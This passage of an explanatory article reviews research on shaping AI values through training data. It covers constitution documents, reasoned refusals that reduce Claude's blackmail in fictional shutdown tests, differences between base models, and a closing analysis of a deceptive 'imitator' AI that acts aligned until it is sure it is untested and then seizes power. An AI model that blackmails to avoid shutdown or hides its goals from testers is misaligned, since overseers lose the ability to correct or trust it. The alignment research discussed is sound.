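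The effect also depended on the training method. In another Gemma model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 points when the model learned from ambiguous examples by copying the answers, but by only 8 points when it learned by trial and reward without reasoning before it answered. A version that did reason first often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

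### Why reasons may teach more than actions

The AI company Anthropic had a similar problem with its model Claude, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests when faced with being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in very similar situations. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

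A refusal without a reason is consistent with many rules, including "don't do this in stories about being shut down". Explaining the refusal eliminates more of them. This may be why the reasons helped so much, although Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand several of their results.

The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. It was a set of conversations, only 3 million tokens in total, in which people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. It worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and did better on a broader check of the model's behaviour. Before training, another copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

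In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Those rewards targeted harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's later training had no safety component, which may be one reason the effects of the early training lasted better at Anthropic. Rewarding good behaviour can also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements outside the areas they had trained on, which persisted under adversarial pressure.

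Anthropic's experiments used models of two sizes from one company. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers' base models may respond differently.

### Does one curriculum work on every base model?

Baines and colleagues put this to the test by repeating the cheese experiment on six base models. Documents praising affordability may make a model favour cheap things whether or not it later sees any cheese examples. To find out whether the documents changed what the model learned from those examples, they calculated

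interaction = effect of the documents with the cheese examples − effect of the documents without them

A positive number means that the documents and the examples achieved more together than their separate effects would suggest.

| Base model | Interaction for affordability | Interaction for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | 0.16* |
| Gemma | 0.12* | 0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | 0.09* |
| Qwen | −0.03 | 0.02 |
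| Mistral Nemo | 0.20* | 0.01 |
| Granite | 0.08* | 0.06* |

The asterisks mark the six clearly significant results, and Gemma's result for America was borderline. The same lesson worked for both values on Granite, for neither on Qwen, and for one value on Llama and the other on Nemo. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so part of this variation may be noise. Still, a developer who tested the method on only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

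Their tests of contrary examples support the same conclusion. They repeated the email agent experiment on both Qwen models, replacing some of the good conversations with bad ones. In the older model, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the conversations were bad, and it returned to its level before any of this training when 20% were bad. The newer model didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the conversations were bad. The documents did protect the older model somewhat, because without them its rate with 2% bad conversations was 65%.

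Even models from one family can need different training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a midtraining method intended to limit how far bad behaviour spreads from later training. The settings that worked best for a model with 120 billion weights did not work at 30 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion.

Other evidence suggests that base models have more in common. In October 2026, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues asked in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* whether developers can predict how training a model on one value will change its other values. They studied four base models, two OLMo and two Qwen, and 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For each of 49 of these values, they trained a separate copy of each base model on that value, then measured how often the copy acted on each of the 66 values in dilemmas.

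The score is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. If a model chose honesty in 40% of dilemmas before training on kindness and 70% afterwards, it gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so the training has an effect of 0.5 on honesty. If it fell to 20% instead, it lost 20 of a possible 40 points, and the effect is −0.5.

The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Liu and colleagues predicted them better by comparing the model's internal activity when it produced answers that supported or opposed each value, which gave a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation is 0.89 for any method that treats two values' effects on each other as equal. So developers can predict some of a lesson's side effects, but far from all.

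The pattern of similarities between values was much the same across the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. A grouping of values based on one OLMo model also helped predict the side effects of training in Qwen models. The models may therefore group values in roughly the same way, which would help a curriculum carry over from one model to another. But two models can group values the same way and still favor different ones, as the inherited biases of reward models show.

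### Passing on a bias through data

Data can also transfer part of one learner's inductive bias to another. In 2020 Samira Abnar and colleagues trained transformers on the outputs of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and found that the transformers generalised more like their teachers. They found a similar effect when a plain network learned from one designed for images. The student kept its own architecture, and the teacher's outputs contained information about how to generalise that was missing from the original training labels.

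Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths later transferred a bias from a Bayesian model to a neural network. They generated many small artificial languages from the Bayesian model's prior, then adjusted the network's initial weights until it could learn a new language of this kind from a few examples, as the Bayesian model does. The trained network could also learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences.

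This comes close to correcting a starting point by teaching, but the teacher must first have the right bias in a form that can generate examples. McCoy and Griffiths could write down a prior over simple grammars, but nobody has done the same for human values. If a developer used an existing AI as the teacher, the pupil could inherit that AI's faults as well.

### Can data expose a perfect imitator?

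The hardest case for any curriculum is a learner that behaves well throughout training for the wrong reasons. Suppose training could produce either an aligned system or an imitator that has other goals but acts exactly like the aligned system until it is sure nobody is testing it. If the aligned system is four times as probable as the imitator before training, it is still four times as probable afterwards, because both predict the same training data. Better data doesn't help, because the imitator would match that too.

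Developers can't solve this by staging the situation in which the two would differ, because any situation they stage is a test, and the imitator acts only when it is certain that the situation is not a test.

The main reply is that training text can describe situations that nobody can stage. For example, it can include accounts of AI systems that have been in use for decades, with many safe opportunities to seize power, and have never taken one. A base model learns from such text what kinds of AI character to expect. An aligned character would pass up every opportunity, while an impatient imitator would sooner or later take one, so these accounts are evidence against imitators. How strong the evidence is depends on the imitator's patience:

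| Chance that the imitator acts at each opportunity | Likelihood ratio for "aligned" after 100 missed opportunities | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 23,000 | over 10⁴³ |
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model starts with a 50% probability that an AI character is aligned, and divides the rest equally among these three kinds of imitator. After 10,000 missed opportunities, the probability that the character is aligned rises to 69%. Further evidence of this kind can raise it to 75% but no higher, because a perfectly patient imitator would miss all of these opportunities too.

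A perfectly patient imitator may be unrealistic. If it waits too long, people may get better at inspecting networks and discover it, or another AI may act first. This gives it some reason to act before its chances of success fall, but it could still wait longer than the period covered by any account in the training data.

The reply and the original argument are partly about different things. The reply concerns the characters that a base model has learned to portray, and Tice and colleagues' results show that text can change how often a model portrays an AI as behaving badly. The original argument concerns the system that does the predicting. If that system had goals of its own and predicted text well in order to survive training, it would predict the stories about patient, trustworthy AI systems just as accurately as an aligned system would, so the stories wouldn't help to distinguish between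 the two.

The argument also assumes that training works like Bayesian inference with fixed hypotheses. But singular learning theory shows that more data can favour one of two solutions that fit equally well. Training might also drop a distinction that never affects the network's error. Either process could just as well remove the aligned system as the imitator, since neither depends on which has good values.

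None of the experiments with alignment documents can distinguish a system that has the intended goals from a perfect imitator, because they all measure observable behaviour, which would be the same in both. To tell the two apart, developers would need something else, such as a reliable way to read a network's goals from its internal workings.
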